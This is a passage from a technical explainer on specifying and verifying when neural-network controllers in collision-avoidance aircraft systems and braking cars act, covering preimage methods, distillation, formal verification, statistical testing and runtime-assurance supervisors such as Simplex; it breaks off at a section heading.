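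Maps of the regions can also reveal mistakes that an accuracy figure doesn't show. Matoba and Fleuret point to a highly accurate network from earlier research that had "islands" of strong right turn inside a region of weak right turn, though the original table had no such islands. A pilot crossing one could be advised to turn hard, then gently, then hard again, while the danger steadily decreased.

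Exact computation is too slow for most networks, so researchers also look for polytopes that are guaranteed to lie inside the preimage. A ReLU neuron's output is never less than its weighted sum or less than zero. In the toy network, *a* is therefore at least 2*v* − *d* and *b* is at least 0, so the score is at least 2*v* − *d*. The system must alert wherever 2*v* − *d* ≥ 1. This gives the first triangle, which makes up two-thirds of the preimage's area, without considering on/off patterns.

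To find the rest, the program splits the input range, for example at 6 km. Below 6 km, *b* is always off, and the same bound gives the first triangle. Above 6 km, *a* is always off, and the bound *b* ≥ *d* + *v* − 10 gives the second. This one split raises the coverage from 67 to 100 per cent. Larger networks need many splits, but the program can stop at any time and the polytopes it has found will be valid.

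Upper bounds show where the system cannot alert. When the intruder is less than 6 km away, 2*v* − *d* lies between −6 and 6, and over that range *a* is at most (2*v* − *d* + 6) / 2. The score is therefore below 1 whenever *d* is greater than 2*v* + 4, so the system does not alert for an intruder 5 km away that is closing at 40 m/s. The bound is loose, since the true boundary is at *d* = 2*v* − 1, but further splits would tighten it.

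*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) introduced this method for finding polytopes inside the preimage. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) improved the splitting and added polytopes that enclose the preimage. The table gives their results for polytopes inside the preimage, with exact computation for comparison. VCAS is a simplified, open-source system for vertical collision avoidance. The parking and VCAS figures are averages over several cases, and the last two rows are for the widest input ranges tested.

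| Task | Hidden neurons | Method | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space | 20 | Exact | 13 | 100% | 53 min |
| Choosing a parking space | 20 | PREMAP | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| VCAS | 21 | Exact | 131 | 100% | 106 min |
| VCAS | 21 | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 128 | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Dubinsrejoin (simulated control task) | 512 | PREMAP | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |

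The exact method could not handle the last two networks. PREMAP reached its targets for them, but the targets were only 75 per cent, and a result made up of 677 polytopes is more useful to a program than to a human reader.

Every input inside the polytopes certainly leads to the action, but Zhang and colleagues estimate coverage by sampling. They also measure it by volume, which treats all inputs as equally likely, so the missing 9 per cent for VCAS could contain very few real encounters or a large share of them.

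An operator can use these approximations to prove that the network meets the specification's must-act and must-not-act requirements without knowing the exact boundary between acting and not acting. The network meets the first if every input that a must-act situation can produce lies in the inner polytopes, and the second if every input that a must-not-act situation can produce lies outside the enclosing polytopes.

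The proof applies only to the network, but an aircraft's trigger includes more than the network. Julian and colleagues describe how ACAS Xu adjusts the scores before choosing an advisory. After a strong turn, for instance, it lowers the score for "clear of conflict" so that the alert does not end too early. A fixed adjustment only changes a constant in the inequalities, so the preimage methods can easily include it. But ACAS Xu also allows for sensor error by averaging the scores over several possible states of the encounter. The advisory then depends on several sets of inputs at once, which makes the preimage much harder to compute.

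Sensor error also limits how far developers can simplify the network. Matoba and Fleuret trained a network to pick the best advisory instead of reproducing all five scores, and two layers of 25 neurons then did about as well as five layers had before. The smaller network is easier to analyse, but it does not produce reliable scores that can be averaged to account for sensor error.

A preimage also covers only one moment. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) address the separate problem of proving that a whole encounter ends safely.

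### Copying the controller into a decision tree

Distillation means training a simpler model to imitate a complicated one. A decision tree is a popular choice for the simpler model because people can read it as a series of tests, such as "is the intruder within 3 km?" and then "is it closing faster than 200 m/s?"

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, extracts a decision tree from a trained network. It runs the network, records the states it reaches and the actions it takes, and trains a tree on these examples. It then lets the tree control the system. The tree makes mistakes and gets into states that the network would have avoided, so VIPER looks up what the network would have done there and adds those answers to the training data for the next tree. It gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would badly hurt performance. After several rounds, VIPER keeps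 the tree that performs best.

If the tree replaces the network in the product, the tree itself triggers the action, so the documentation is exact. If the network stays in service and the tree only goes into the safety file, the operator has documented a different controller and has to measure how closely the tree and the network agree.

A distilled rule can agree with a network in every visited state but disagree in many others. Suppose someone distils the toy network from flights in which no intruder was more than 7 km away, and gets the rule "alert when *d* ≤ 2*v* − 1". The rule agrees with the network in every recorded state, but disagrees in 10 per cent of cases over the full range of inputs because it lacks the second triangle. An attacker would have good reason to plant a hidden trigger in a region like this, which the recorded flights didn't cover.

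Even on visited states, a single percentage for agreement can mislead. If the network alerts in one state out of 1,000, a tree that never alerts agrees with it 99.9 per cent of the time. The operator should therefore report both how often the tree alerts when the network does and how often the network alerts when the tree does.

A faithful tree may also be too large to read. Julian and colleagues tried compressing the ACAS Xu table into decision trees. Trees of up to 100 MB chose the wrong advisory in more than 6 per cent of states, three times the error of a 2.4 MB network. These trees imitated the table rather than a network, but imitating a network is likely to be similarly difficult. A tree tests one input at a time, so it must approximate a slanted boundary such as *d* = 2*v* − 1 with many small steps.

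When the possible inputs are finite, a program can check whether a network agrees with the original table on every one. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for VCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HCAS. They compared each network with the table at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever the two differed, so the combined system matches the table at every grid point. The networks alone matched at least 97 per cent of the entries, so one HCAS network, with 53,792 grid points, needs at most about 1,600 stored corrections.

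Real aircraft also fly between grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's direction, or one every 9 degrees if evenly spaced. At a distance of 20,000 feet, neighbouring values are about 3,100 feet apart. Christensen and colleagues note that an earlier version of the method checked whole boxes instead of single points, which covered the space in between. But that study considered only one pair of speeds and one value for the time to closest approach, and still had to check 304,000 boxes. Rounding every measurement to the nearest grid point would also solve this problem, but it would lose the smooth behaviour that produced the earlier alert described above.

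### Asking "when do you do that?"

In 2017, Hayes and Shah proposed a method that lets a person ask a robot "when do you do X?" and get an answer built from named predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the situation. Engineers choose the predicates in advance. To answer, the program sorts recorded states by whether the controller took the action, evaluates the predicates in each state, and looks for the shortest logical description that separates the two groups.

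Suppose the predicates for an aircraft are "near", "fast" and "level" (at a similar altitude), and that the system turned in three of the eight possible combinations:

| Near | Fast | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in "fast", so they merge into "near and level". The first and third merge into "fast and level". The answer is "when the intruder is level with me and is either near or closing fast", which a pilot can understand immediately.

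The description can only make distinctions that its predicates express. If "near" means within 3 km and the network's real boundary is at 3.4 km, no combination of the three predicates will express that boundary. Some recorded states will then have identical predicates but different actions, and engineers should treat these visible conflicts as a sign that they need a new predicate. Combinations that never occur in the recorded states are more dangerous, because programs that shorten logical descriptions can treat them as either a yes or a no, whichever makes the description shorter. The description may then cover situations for which there is no evidence.

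Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, object that describing a learned policy reveals only which action the system takes in which state, and that the only reason it provides for an action is that the action should maximise the total reward. This is a serious limitation for a household robot that has to justify its actions to its owner, but it matters much less for a trigger specification, since the information needed there is when the controller acts.

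Predicates about a single moment cannot express how long a condition lasts or the order of events. Temporal logic adds operators for time, such as "always during the next 20 steps" and "at some point within 20 steps". An engineer can mine a formula from behaviour by fitting the numbers in a template to the logs. One template for an end-to-end driving policy might be "the car brakes when time to collision stays below *c* for three frames". Suppose the car braked every time the value stayed at or below 1.4 seconds for three frames, and never braked when it stayed above 1.7. If the log contains no cases in between, any *c* between 1.4 and 1.7 seconds fits equally well. The engineer should either report the whole range or run tests within it.

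*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains* (Rens, Yang and colleagues, 2022) learns formulas from states that an expert has labelled safe or unsafe. The method therefore captures the expert's judgement, although the expert can label the states with a particular controller in mind. The paper tests the method on an artificial problem. Its formulas can join conditions with "and" but not with "or", so the pilot's answer above would need two formulas.

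Translating a formula into English can also introduce errors. In an example by Rens and colleagues, containers of lithium and of water-based substances must be in different trucks "within 20 steps (minutes)" with 80 per cent certainty. The formula beside it uses the operator for "always", which requires the containers to be apart for all 20 minutes. Someone who copied only the sentence into a safety document would let them share a truck for the first 19 minutes. The document should include the formula, and a second person should check the translation.

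### What the operator may write

The methods justify different kinds of statement, illustrated here with the toy network and invented figures.

| Result | Status | Permissible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Exact preimage, or polytopes inside it | Guarantee | "Network 4.2 alerts for every input with *d* ≤ 2*v* − 1." |
| Polytopes enclosing the preimage | Guarantee | "Below 6 km, network 4.2 never alerts when *d* > 2*v* + 4." |
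| Decision tree | Approximation with measured fidelity | "In 50,000 states from test flights in March, the tree alerted in 96% of the cases in which the network did, and the network in 94% of the cases in which the tree did." |
| Answer to a query, or mined formula | Hypothesis | "In the recorded flights, the system turned when the intruder was level and either near or closing fast. We found no exception in 2,000 alerts." |

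Each statement must give the controller's version number, because retraining invalidates all earlier statements. A guarantee must also give the range of inputs for which the program proved it.

An operator can sometimes prove that a hypothesis about a network always holds. Proving or refuting one specific claim is a narrower task than describing everything the network does. If a query suggests that the toy network alerts only when *d* ≤ 2*v* − 1, a verification program can search for an exception. It would find one at 9 km and 200 m/s, where the score is 2. It therefore makes sense to derive short, readable conditions from recorded behaviour, then try to prove the ones that matter most for safety.

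### Do these methods work for cameras?

The main objection is that collision-avoidance networks are unusually easy to analyse because they have only a handful of inputs, whereas a driving camera produces millions of pixel values. Even the full ACAS X is much harder to analyse than the examples above. According to Christensen and colleagues, its state spaces are up to 10,000 times as large as the tables for HCAS and VCAS.

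In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska (2025) improved PREMAP enough to analyse convolutional networks, the usual type for images, including one that classifies traffic signs. They take one photograph, choose a patch at a fixed position, and let the pixels in the patch take any colour, to represent a sticker or sunlight on the sign. The program finds patch contents for which the network is guaranteed to classify the sign correctly, and estimates what share of all possible contents these make up. The new version of PREMAP completed almost twice as many cases as the old one.

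This is useful evidence about robustness, but it is far from a trigger because it applies to only one photograph and one patch. Difficulty can also rise very quickly with the size of the patch. When Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on small images of handwritten digits, it covered all possible contents of a 3 × 3 patch at the centre in under three seconds. For a 4 × 4 patch, it had covered only 43 per cent after more than eight minutes.

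Even with faster computers, some preimages would be hard to interpret, because a preimage consists of conditions on the network's inputs. A pilot can understand these conditions for ACAS Xu, where the inputs are distances and speeds. When the input is a camera image, the conditions are on brightness values, and nobody can work out from an inequality with three million of them whether the car will brake for a person with an umbrella.

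The objection therefore holds for guarantees about a complete camera-based controller, and the 2025 and 2026 papers do not overturn it. It does not apply in the same way to the other methods. Engineers can label recorded or simulated scenes with predicates such as "pedestrian within 20 m", "dark" and "carrying an umbrella", then use a query or a decision tree to describe when the car brakes. This gives a hypothesis or a measured approximation in terms people can check. When a separate network or rule turns a list of objects into a braking command, engineers can also compute the preimage for that part alone and test perception separately.

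Many engineers instead use a heat map, which colours the pixels that most influenced the network's output for one image. A heat map does not specify the conditions under which the network acts, though one that highlights a pedestrian's legs may be reassuring. For example, at a closing speed of 200 m/s, the toy network alerts for an intruder 2 km away but not for one 3.5 km away. In both cases, an extra kilometre lowers the score by 1 and an extra 100 m/s raises it by 2, so a heat map based on these sensitivities would be identical even though the network alerts in only one case.

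Sakai and Nagai sensibly regard such displays as debugging tools. If the map for a false activation highlights a bus shelter, an engineer can edit the shelter out of the image and run the network again. If the output no longer triggers braking, the engineer can test on other images whether bus shelters cause false activations.

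## How is the documented trigger checked against the real system?

The documents for a learned trigger can contain three different claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others. The examples below use the fictional car with pedestrian braking.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The network gives the specified output throughout a region | The score is at least 0.9 for every input in a stated range | A proof about the network |
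| The controller keeps the system safe as it acts again and again | The car stops before it reaches the pedestrian | An analysis of the network, brakes and motion together |
| The fleet acts at the documented rate | At most one false activation per 500,000 km | A count over many kilometres of use |

If a car's brakes respond too slowly, it can hit people even when its network gives the right score at every moment. A car that always stops in time may still brake for shadows far more often than its specification allows.

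### Proving one property of a network

To check a property, a program searches for an input that violates it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, did this for the 45 networks of an early ACAS Xu prototype, which had 300 hidden neurons each. One property states that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. The formal version defines those words:

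- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead.
- Its heading is within about 2.4 degrees of directly opposite.
- The aircraft itself flies at 980 ft/s or more, and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more.

The program adds the unwanted result, that "clear of conflict" gets the best score, as a condition and looks for an input that meets all the conditions at once. If none exists, the property holds for every input in the range, including those between test points. If one exists, an engineer can run it through the network and see the wrong advisory.

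With 300 neurons, there are far too many on/off patterns to try them all. Reluplex mostly avoids this by temporarily allowing a mismatch between a neuron's input and output, then correcting it. In the paper's small example, a network computes max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), and the program checks whether any *x* between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every value at zero. The output is too low, so the program raises it to 0.5, which forces the first neuron's output up to 0.5. That neuron's input is still 0, so the program raises it to 0.5, and *x* becomes 0.5. The other neuron now has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, so all the values are consistent and *x* = 0.5 is a solution.

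The program splits a neuron into separate "on" and "off" cases only after repairing it five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the neurons often settled all the others.

The property about an approaching intruder held in all 42 networks to which it applied, and the proofs took just under eight hours in total. Another property states that the network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are 100 seconds from losing vertical separation. The program ran out of time checking this property, which is a must-not-act requirement over the network's entire input range.

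Two properties failed. In one network, the program found an input for which the advisory was inconsistent with the original score table, and the developers planned to correct this by retraining. The other property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder, failed in 35 of 36 networks. The team later accepted this behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. A counterexample can therefore mean that the specification needs correcting, and someone has to decide whether the fault is in the specification or the network.

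### How good are the tools now?

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification programs. The organisers run every program on rented computers of equal cost. The ACAS Xu part has 186 checks based on the ten original properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

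Thirteen programs took part. The winner, α,β-CROWN, and its closest rivals calculate bounds on a network's output and split the problem where the bounds are too loose, much as PREMAP does. Programs earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Even so, eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94.

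Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network. Checking a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder, and Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring programs to supply a proof of such claims. Until then, an operator who relies on a guarantee should check that two independently written programs give the same result, and record the version of each.

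Rounding can also affect the result of a check. *Reluplex* used rounded arithmetic for speed and did not guarantee that its answers were free of rounding errors. The 2026 organisers specified the software for evaluating counterexamples, because an input very close to a boundary can violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. Engineers should therefore rerun borderline cases on the computer that the car or aircraft will use.

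Image networks remain difficult to verify. In preparing one part of the contest, researchers gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks. Each check tested whether slight changes in brightness could alter the network's answer for one image of at most 64 by 64 pixels. About 5 per cent of the checks ran out of time, and 14 per cent did for the hardest network, although the researchers had trained all six networks to make such proofs easier. The program proved the answer correct and stable for 28 to 66 per cent of images, depending on the network. As with the traffic-sign network, each proof covers only one photograph.

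### From one advisory to a whole encounter

The property about an approaching intruder says very little about safety. Two aircraft that are 1,800 ft apart and closing at 980 + 960 = 1,940 ft/s meet in 0.93 seconds. In that time *t*, an aircraft with speed *v* and turn rate ω moves sideways by about

½ × *v* × ω × *t*² = ½ × 980 × 0.052 × 0.93² ≈ 22 ft

for a strong turn of 3 degrees (0.052 radians) per second. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 ft horizontally, so at equal altitude the turn that the proof guarantees comes far too late. Safety depends on the advisories given earlier, and on whether they work together.

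*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* gives a more general reason to study the whole system. Aviation standards call for a complete specification of each component, and a network's training examples do not provide one. The paper therefore proposes proving that the network and aircraft together cannot reach a collision.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof by working backwards. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately and exactly. These assumptions favoured the system, so if the networks still failed, pilot delay or sensor noise could not be the cause.

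The search begins with every possible near mid-air collision, divided into about 1.27 million small groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, the program works out where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the last command was, for example, a strong left turn. It then runs the network on that earlier state. If the network does not command a strong left turn, the path is impossible and the program drops it. Otherwise, it goes back another second. If it reaches a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's range, it has found an encounter that begins safely and ends in a near collision.

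To keep the number of network inputs finite, the program rounds positions, speeds and headings to fixed steps. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each suspicious encounter on the original system without rounding. They usually found a genuine failure in less than a minute.

In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder had passed directly behind the aircraft, so the network's input for that angle jumped from −180 to 180 degrees even though the physical situation had barely changed. A check of each advisory in isolation could easily miss this failure, because it depends on two successive advisories that undo each other.

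Many failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, they proved in 32 minutes that the rounded version was safe. The proof does not cover the original version, so a manufacturer relying on it would have to build the rounding into the product. The proof also checks positions only once a second, and two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,000 ft/s each can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second. A full proof would need an extra margin to account for movement between checks.

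### Putting a probability on an encounter

Proofs that a collision can never happen need strict assumptions. If an intruder aircraft may accelerate freely, some sequence of movements, however unlikely, will probably lead to a collision. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) instead calculated an upper limit on the probability of a collision. They studied networks for vertical collision avoidance, loosely modelled on ACAS X.

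The aircraft model is probabilistic. The intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or keep its vertical speed. The aircraft carrying the system responds to each advisory a second late, and after an instruction to climb or descend it accelerates the wrong way 20 per cent of the time.

The method divides all situations into cells, and a verification program lists every advisory that the network could give somewhere in each cell. Cells where a near collision is occurring get a probability of 1. The probability for any other cell is

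*P* = the largest value, over those advisories, of Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> × *P*<sub>i</sub>

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the chance of each outcome and *P*<sub>i</sub> is the highest probability in any cell which that outcome could reach. Suppose the network might advise a climb in one cell, with outcomes of 50, 30 and 20 per cent that lead to probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20. The sum is 0.051. If the network might instead give no alert somewhere in the same cell, and the sum for that is 0.089, the whole cell gets 0.089. The result can be too high but never too low.

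This caution can make the calculated limit too high to be useful. In a simplified test with an intruder descending at 90 ft/s, the first upper limit on the probability was 1.0, which holds for any system. Dividing the dangerous cells more finely lowered the limit to 0.0268 without any change to the network. For the full problem, Katz and colleagues proved that the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 for any encounter that starts 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The calculation took about ten days. An early run also exposed an error in how the networks had been generated.

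The limit of 0.0605 applies to the worst starting position, and only if real aircraft behave like the model. To convert it to an hourly rate, an operator needs to know how often such encounters occur. If the worst kind occurred once in 1,000 flight hours (an invented figure), the limit would allow up to one near collision about every 16,500 hours. Aviation rules can require less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Not every near collision is a catastrophe, but the gap is very large. The method also works only for controllers with few inputs, so it cannot cover one that drives from camera images.

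### Counting hours without a false activation

The documented rate is a claim about actual use, so somebody has to count. Suppose false activations occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e<sup>−λ*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a run this clean would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

e<sup>−λ*n*</sup> = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

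This is called the rule of three. To show that a controller has fewer than one false activation per 100,000 hours, a team therefore needs about 300,000 hours without any. If false activations do occur, it needs more:

| False activations seen | Upper bound on the hourly rate | Hours needed to show fewer than one per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / *n* | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / *n* | 630,000 |

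Supporting the fictional car's limit of one false activation per 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours of driving, or 1.5 million km, without a false activation. A hundred test cars driven eight hours a day would need 38 days to do this. A limit of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

A good controller can also fail this kind of test. If the car's true rate of false activations is half the permitted one, the chance of 30,000 hours without a false activation is only e<sup>−1.5</sup>, or 22 per cent. A manufacturer should therefore plan for a few false activations. It should also decide the length of the test in advance, because stopping as soon as the figures look good makes the bound too optimistic.

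For missed activations, the team counts cases instead of hours. If the true chance of a miss is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The fictional specification allows one miss in 200 simulated cases, and the team needs about 600 cases without a miss to support that rate. After seven successful runs on a test track, the team still can't rule out a miss rate of 35 per cent.

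The overall activation rate is quicker to check. The predicted rate in the specification is one activation per 50,000 km, so the test cars should have about 30 in 1.5 million km, give or take five or six. If they have 55, the documented rate is almost certainly wrong, even if every activation was justified.

All of these bounds depend on conditions that the test report should state:

- The roads, weather and traffic in the test resemble those in service.
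- Separate hours give separate evidence. Cars that pass the same 50 bus shelters every day learn little about other shelters.
- The team detects every false activation, including brief ones that a driver might not report.
- The software, weights and threshold stay the same. Retraining sets the count back to zero unless the team can show that the trigger did not change.

### Simulated hours and deliberate searches

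Simulation can supply millions of hours cheaply, but those hours count towards the rule of three only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes false activations. A simulator that gives the controller a perfect list of objects cannot show how often the camera system misclassifies a shadow as a person. The Volvo simulation of the Tempe crash had this limitation because it assumed ideal sensors.

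Random simulation can also miss rare failures that are already known to exist. Bak and Tran ran 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks, and repeated this 100 times. When the aircraft began at different altitudes, a batch found 0.07 near collisions on average, so more than nine in ten batches should find none. By the rule of three, a batch with none shows that fewer than one in 500,000 such encounters fails. That bound is correct, but it doesn't describe the failures. In all 150 million of these encounters, no aircraft faster than 343 ft/s had a near collision. The backward search found one at 964 ft/s, so an operator who relied on the random runs might wrongly have declared faster aircraft safe.

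A targeted search can find a controller's failures even when the simulator is too complex to run backwards. For example, a search program can vary a pedestrian's speed, the light and when the pedestrian steps out, measure how close the car comes to the pedestrian, and keep the changes that reduce the gap. After a few hundred rounds, it may reach a combination that random sampling would take years to produce. Engineers can then correct the fault and add the case to their permanent tests. A search that finds nothing does not prove that the system is safe, since the program may have looked in the wrong places.

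A targeted search is designed to find difficult cases, so its share of failures is not a rate for the road either. To estimate a rate, the team also needs to know how often those cases occur. Suppose the car brakes falsely in 20 of 1,000 simulated passes of a bus shelter in heavy rain, and real cars pass one in heavy rain every 10,000 km. The estimated rate is then one false activation per 10,000 / 0.02 = 500,000 km, so bus shelters alone use up the car's entire allowance. Any error in the figure for how often cars pass shelters in heavy rain carries over to this estimate.

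### What moved after retraining?

Retraining can change a network's trigger without changing its accuracy. The operator can detect this by running the old and new versions on the same stored inputs and listing every case where their decisions differ. This invented comparison is between versions 4.2 and 4.3 of the fictional car's network. The stored cases include many difficult scenes, so errors are more common among them than on the road.

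| Stored cases | Number | Errors in 4.2 | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors in 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must act: pedestrian by day | 600 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Must act: pedestrian at night | 400 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| Must not act: bus shelter | 1,000 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| Must not act: guardrail | 8,000 | 50 | 10 | 35 | 75 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 47 | 47 | 100 |

Both versions are 99 per cent accurate, and each misses 20 pedestrians and brakes falsely 80 times, so even counting the two kinds of error separately shows no change. Yet the new version misses more than twice as many pedestrians at night, and it brakes falsely much less often at bus shelters but much more often at guardrails. Accuracy doesn't depend on the conditions in which errors occur, so improvements in some conditions can hide a deterioration in others.

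The operator should review all 94 flips in these two regions. The 12 new misses at night are the most urgent, and a team might reasonably refuse to release version 4.3 because of them. The review should include the corrected errors because the network may now be braking correctly for an irrelevant reason, such as a feature of one test track.

Flips between versions in the undecided band are not errors, so accuracy does not count them. If the old version braked in 400 of 2,000 stored dusk scenes and the new one brakes in 900, drivers will notice, and the expected activation rate in the specification will be wrong. The operator should at least count these flips and look at a sample.

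The comparison between versions must use whole recorded sequences, because the trigger depends on memory as well as on the current frame. It should also include scores. A drop in a pedestrian's score from 0.98 to 0.91 doesn't change the decision at a threshold of 0.9, but many such drops show that the safety margin is shrinking. Once the versions disagree, the rest of the recording may no longer apply. If version 4.3 brakes half a second earlier, the recorded images still show a car that kept going, so the team needs a simulator to find out what would have happened next.

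A list with no flips suggests that flips are rare but doesn't rule them out. By the rule of three, finding none in 30,000 randomly chosen one-second windows is still consistent with one in every 10,000 windows, or one every 2.8 hours of driving.

A proof could close that gap by showing that no input in a region makes the old version brake but not the new one. The specification format introduced by the 2026 verification contest can describe several networks in one property, which this comparison requires. But a program must still analyse both networks at once. *Reluplex* tried a similar check with two copies of the same network, which doubled the number of neurons, and succeeded only on small networks.

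## Can a written trigger be put around a learned controller?

A team that cannot prove what a network will do can still put a supervisor around it to limit the effects of its commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this as a complement to testing and verification, which cannot cover every situation a learned controller will meet in use.

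*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a supervisor works. A monitor watches the vehicle's state and the main controller's proposed command. A switching condition determines whether that command goes through. If the command is blocked, a backup controller acts instead, for example by braking in a straight line. Another condition determines when the main controller gets control back.

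None of this depends on how the network works, so retraining does not change the switching condition or undo a proof about the backup.

### When must the backup take over?

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. The supervisor therefore has to switch to the backup controller while it can still stop the car.

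Let *d* be the distance to a stationary obstacle, *v* the car's speed and *b* the deceleration that the backup can achieve. By the stopping-distance formula used earlier, the car is recoverable if

*d* ≥ *v*² / (2*b*)

Switching at the edge of this region would be too late, because the supervisor checks only at intervals and the brakes take time to respond. Let *T* be the longest time between one check and the moment when the backup's brakes could take hold. The learned controller may still be driving during that time, and an engineer who knows nothing about it has to assume that it accelerates as hard as the car can, at *a*. The car then covers *vT* + *aT*² / 2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *aT*. It will still be recoverable at the end if

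*d* ≥ *vT* + *aT*² / 2 + (*v* + *aT*)² / (2*b*)

The learned controller may continue while this inequality holds, and the backup takes over at the first check where the inequality fails. The inequality still held at the previous check, so the brakes engage while the car can still stop. This argument applies to any learned controller.

The table applies the formula to a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with invented values for the car.

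| Assumptions | Distance at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|
| Braking at 5 m/s², no delay | 40 m |
| The same, with a delay of 0.5 s at steady speed | 50 m |
| The same, with acceleration of 2 m/s² during the delay | 54.4 m |
| The same, but braking at only 3 m/s² on a wet road | 83.8 m |

If the engineer assumed a dry road and the road is wet, the car can still hit the obstacle at about 13 m/s, even though the supervisor works as written and the backup takes over at 54.4 m.

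*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common general version of this method, which shrinks the recoverable region by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long a time step lasts. The region is easy to find for a car on a straight road but hard to find for an aircraft with many variables. Engineers can calculate it in advance, which makes the check quick but often leaves out many recoverable states. Or the supervisor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre during operation, which takes more computing and becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats the balance between the amount of computing and overcaution as the main difficulty in deriving a switching condition.

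### Simplex and ASTM F3269

The best-known form of this design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that engineers certify the backup and the switching logic in advance but can leave the main controller uncertified.

In the traditional version, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. That may suit a plant whose engineers can repair the faulty program, but a car would be of little use if one false alarm permanently ended normal driving. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a way to return control to the network and retrained it after takeovers. They applied the design to a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

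Handing control back at the same threshold that took it away can make the system switch rapidly back and forth between controllers. Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*, avoided this in a small racing car whose steering network had learned only to avoid walls. A single laser reading of 1.2 units or less to an object ahead rules out normal driving and can stop the car. The car then needs six consecutive readings above 1.2 before it can resume, so one bad reading cannot restart it.

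Certifying the backup in advance rules out some of the best candidates, such as planners that search for a new route at every step. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance certification with a check during operation. The backup produces a manoeuvre, and the supervisor simulates it before relying on it. If the backup later fails to find a safe manoeuvre, the vehicle follows the last one that passed the check. In a case study with simulated F-16s, this prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

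Hobbs and colleagues identify ASTM F3269 as the first ASTM standard for this kind of supervisor on unmanned aircraft. Its first edition followed Simplex, and the second opened the way to supervisors that adjust a command instead of replacing it, for example by reducing acceleration before full braking becomes necessary. The architecture allows several recovery functions, such as those for avoiding other aircraft, the ground and no-fly zones. The conditions for two of these functions can hold at once. One research design responds to the most critical threat first, so the aircraft might enter a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground. The specification's priority field should state this order.

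### Shields that learn, and learning behind a shield

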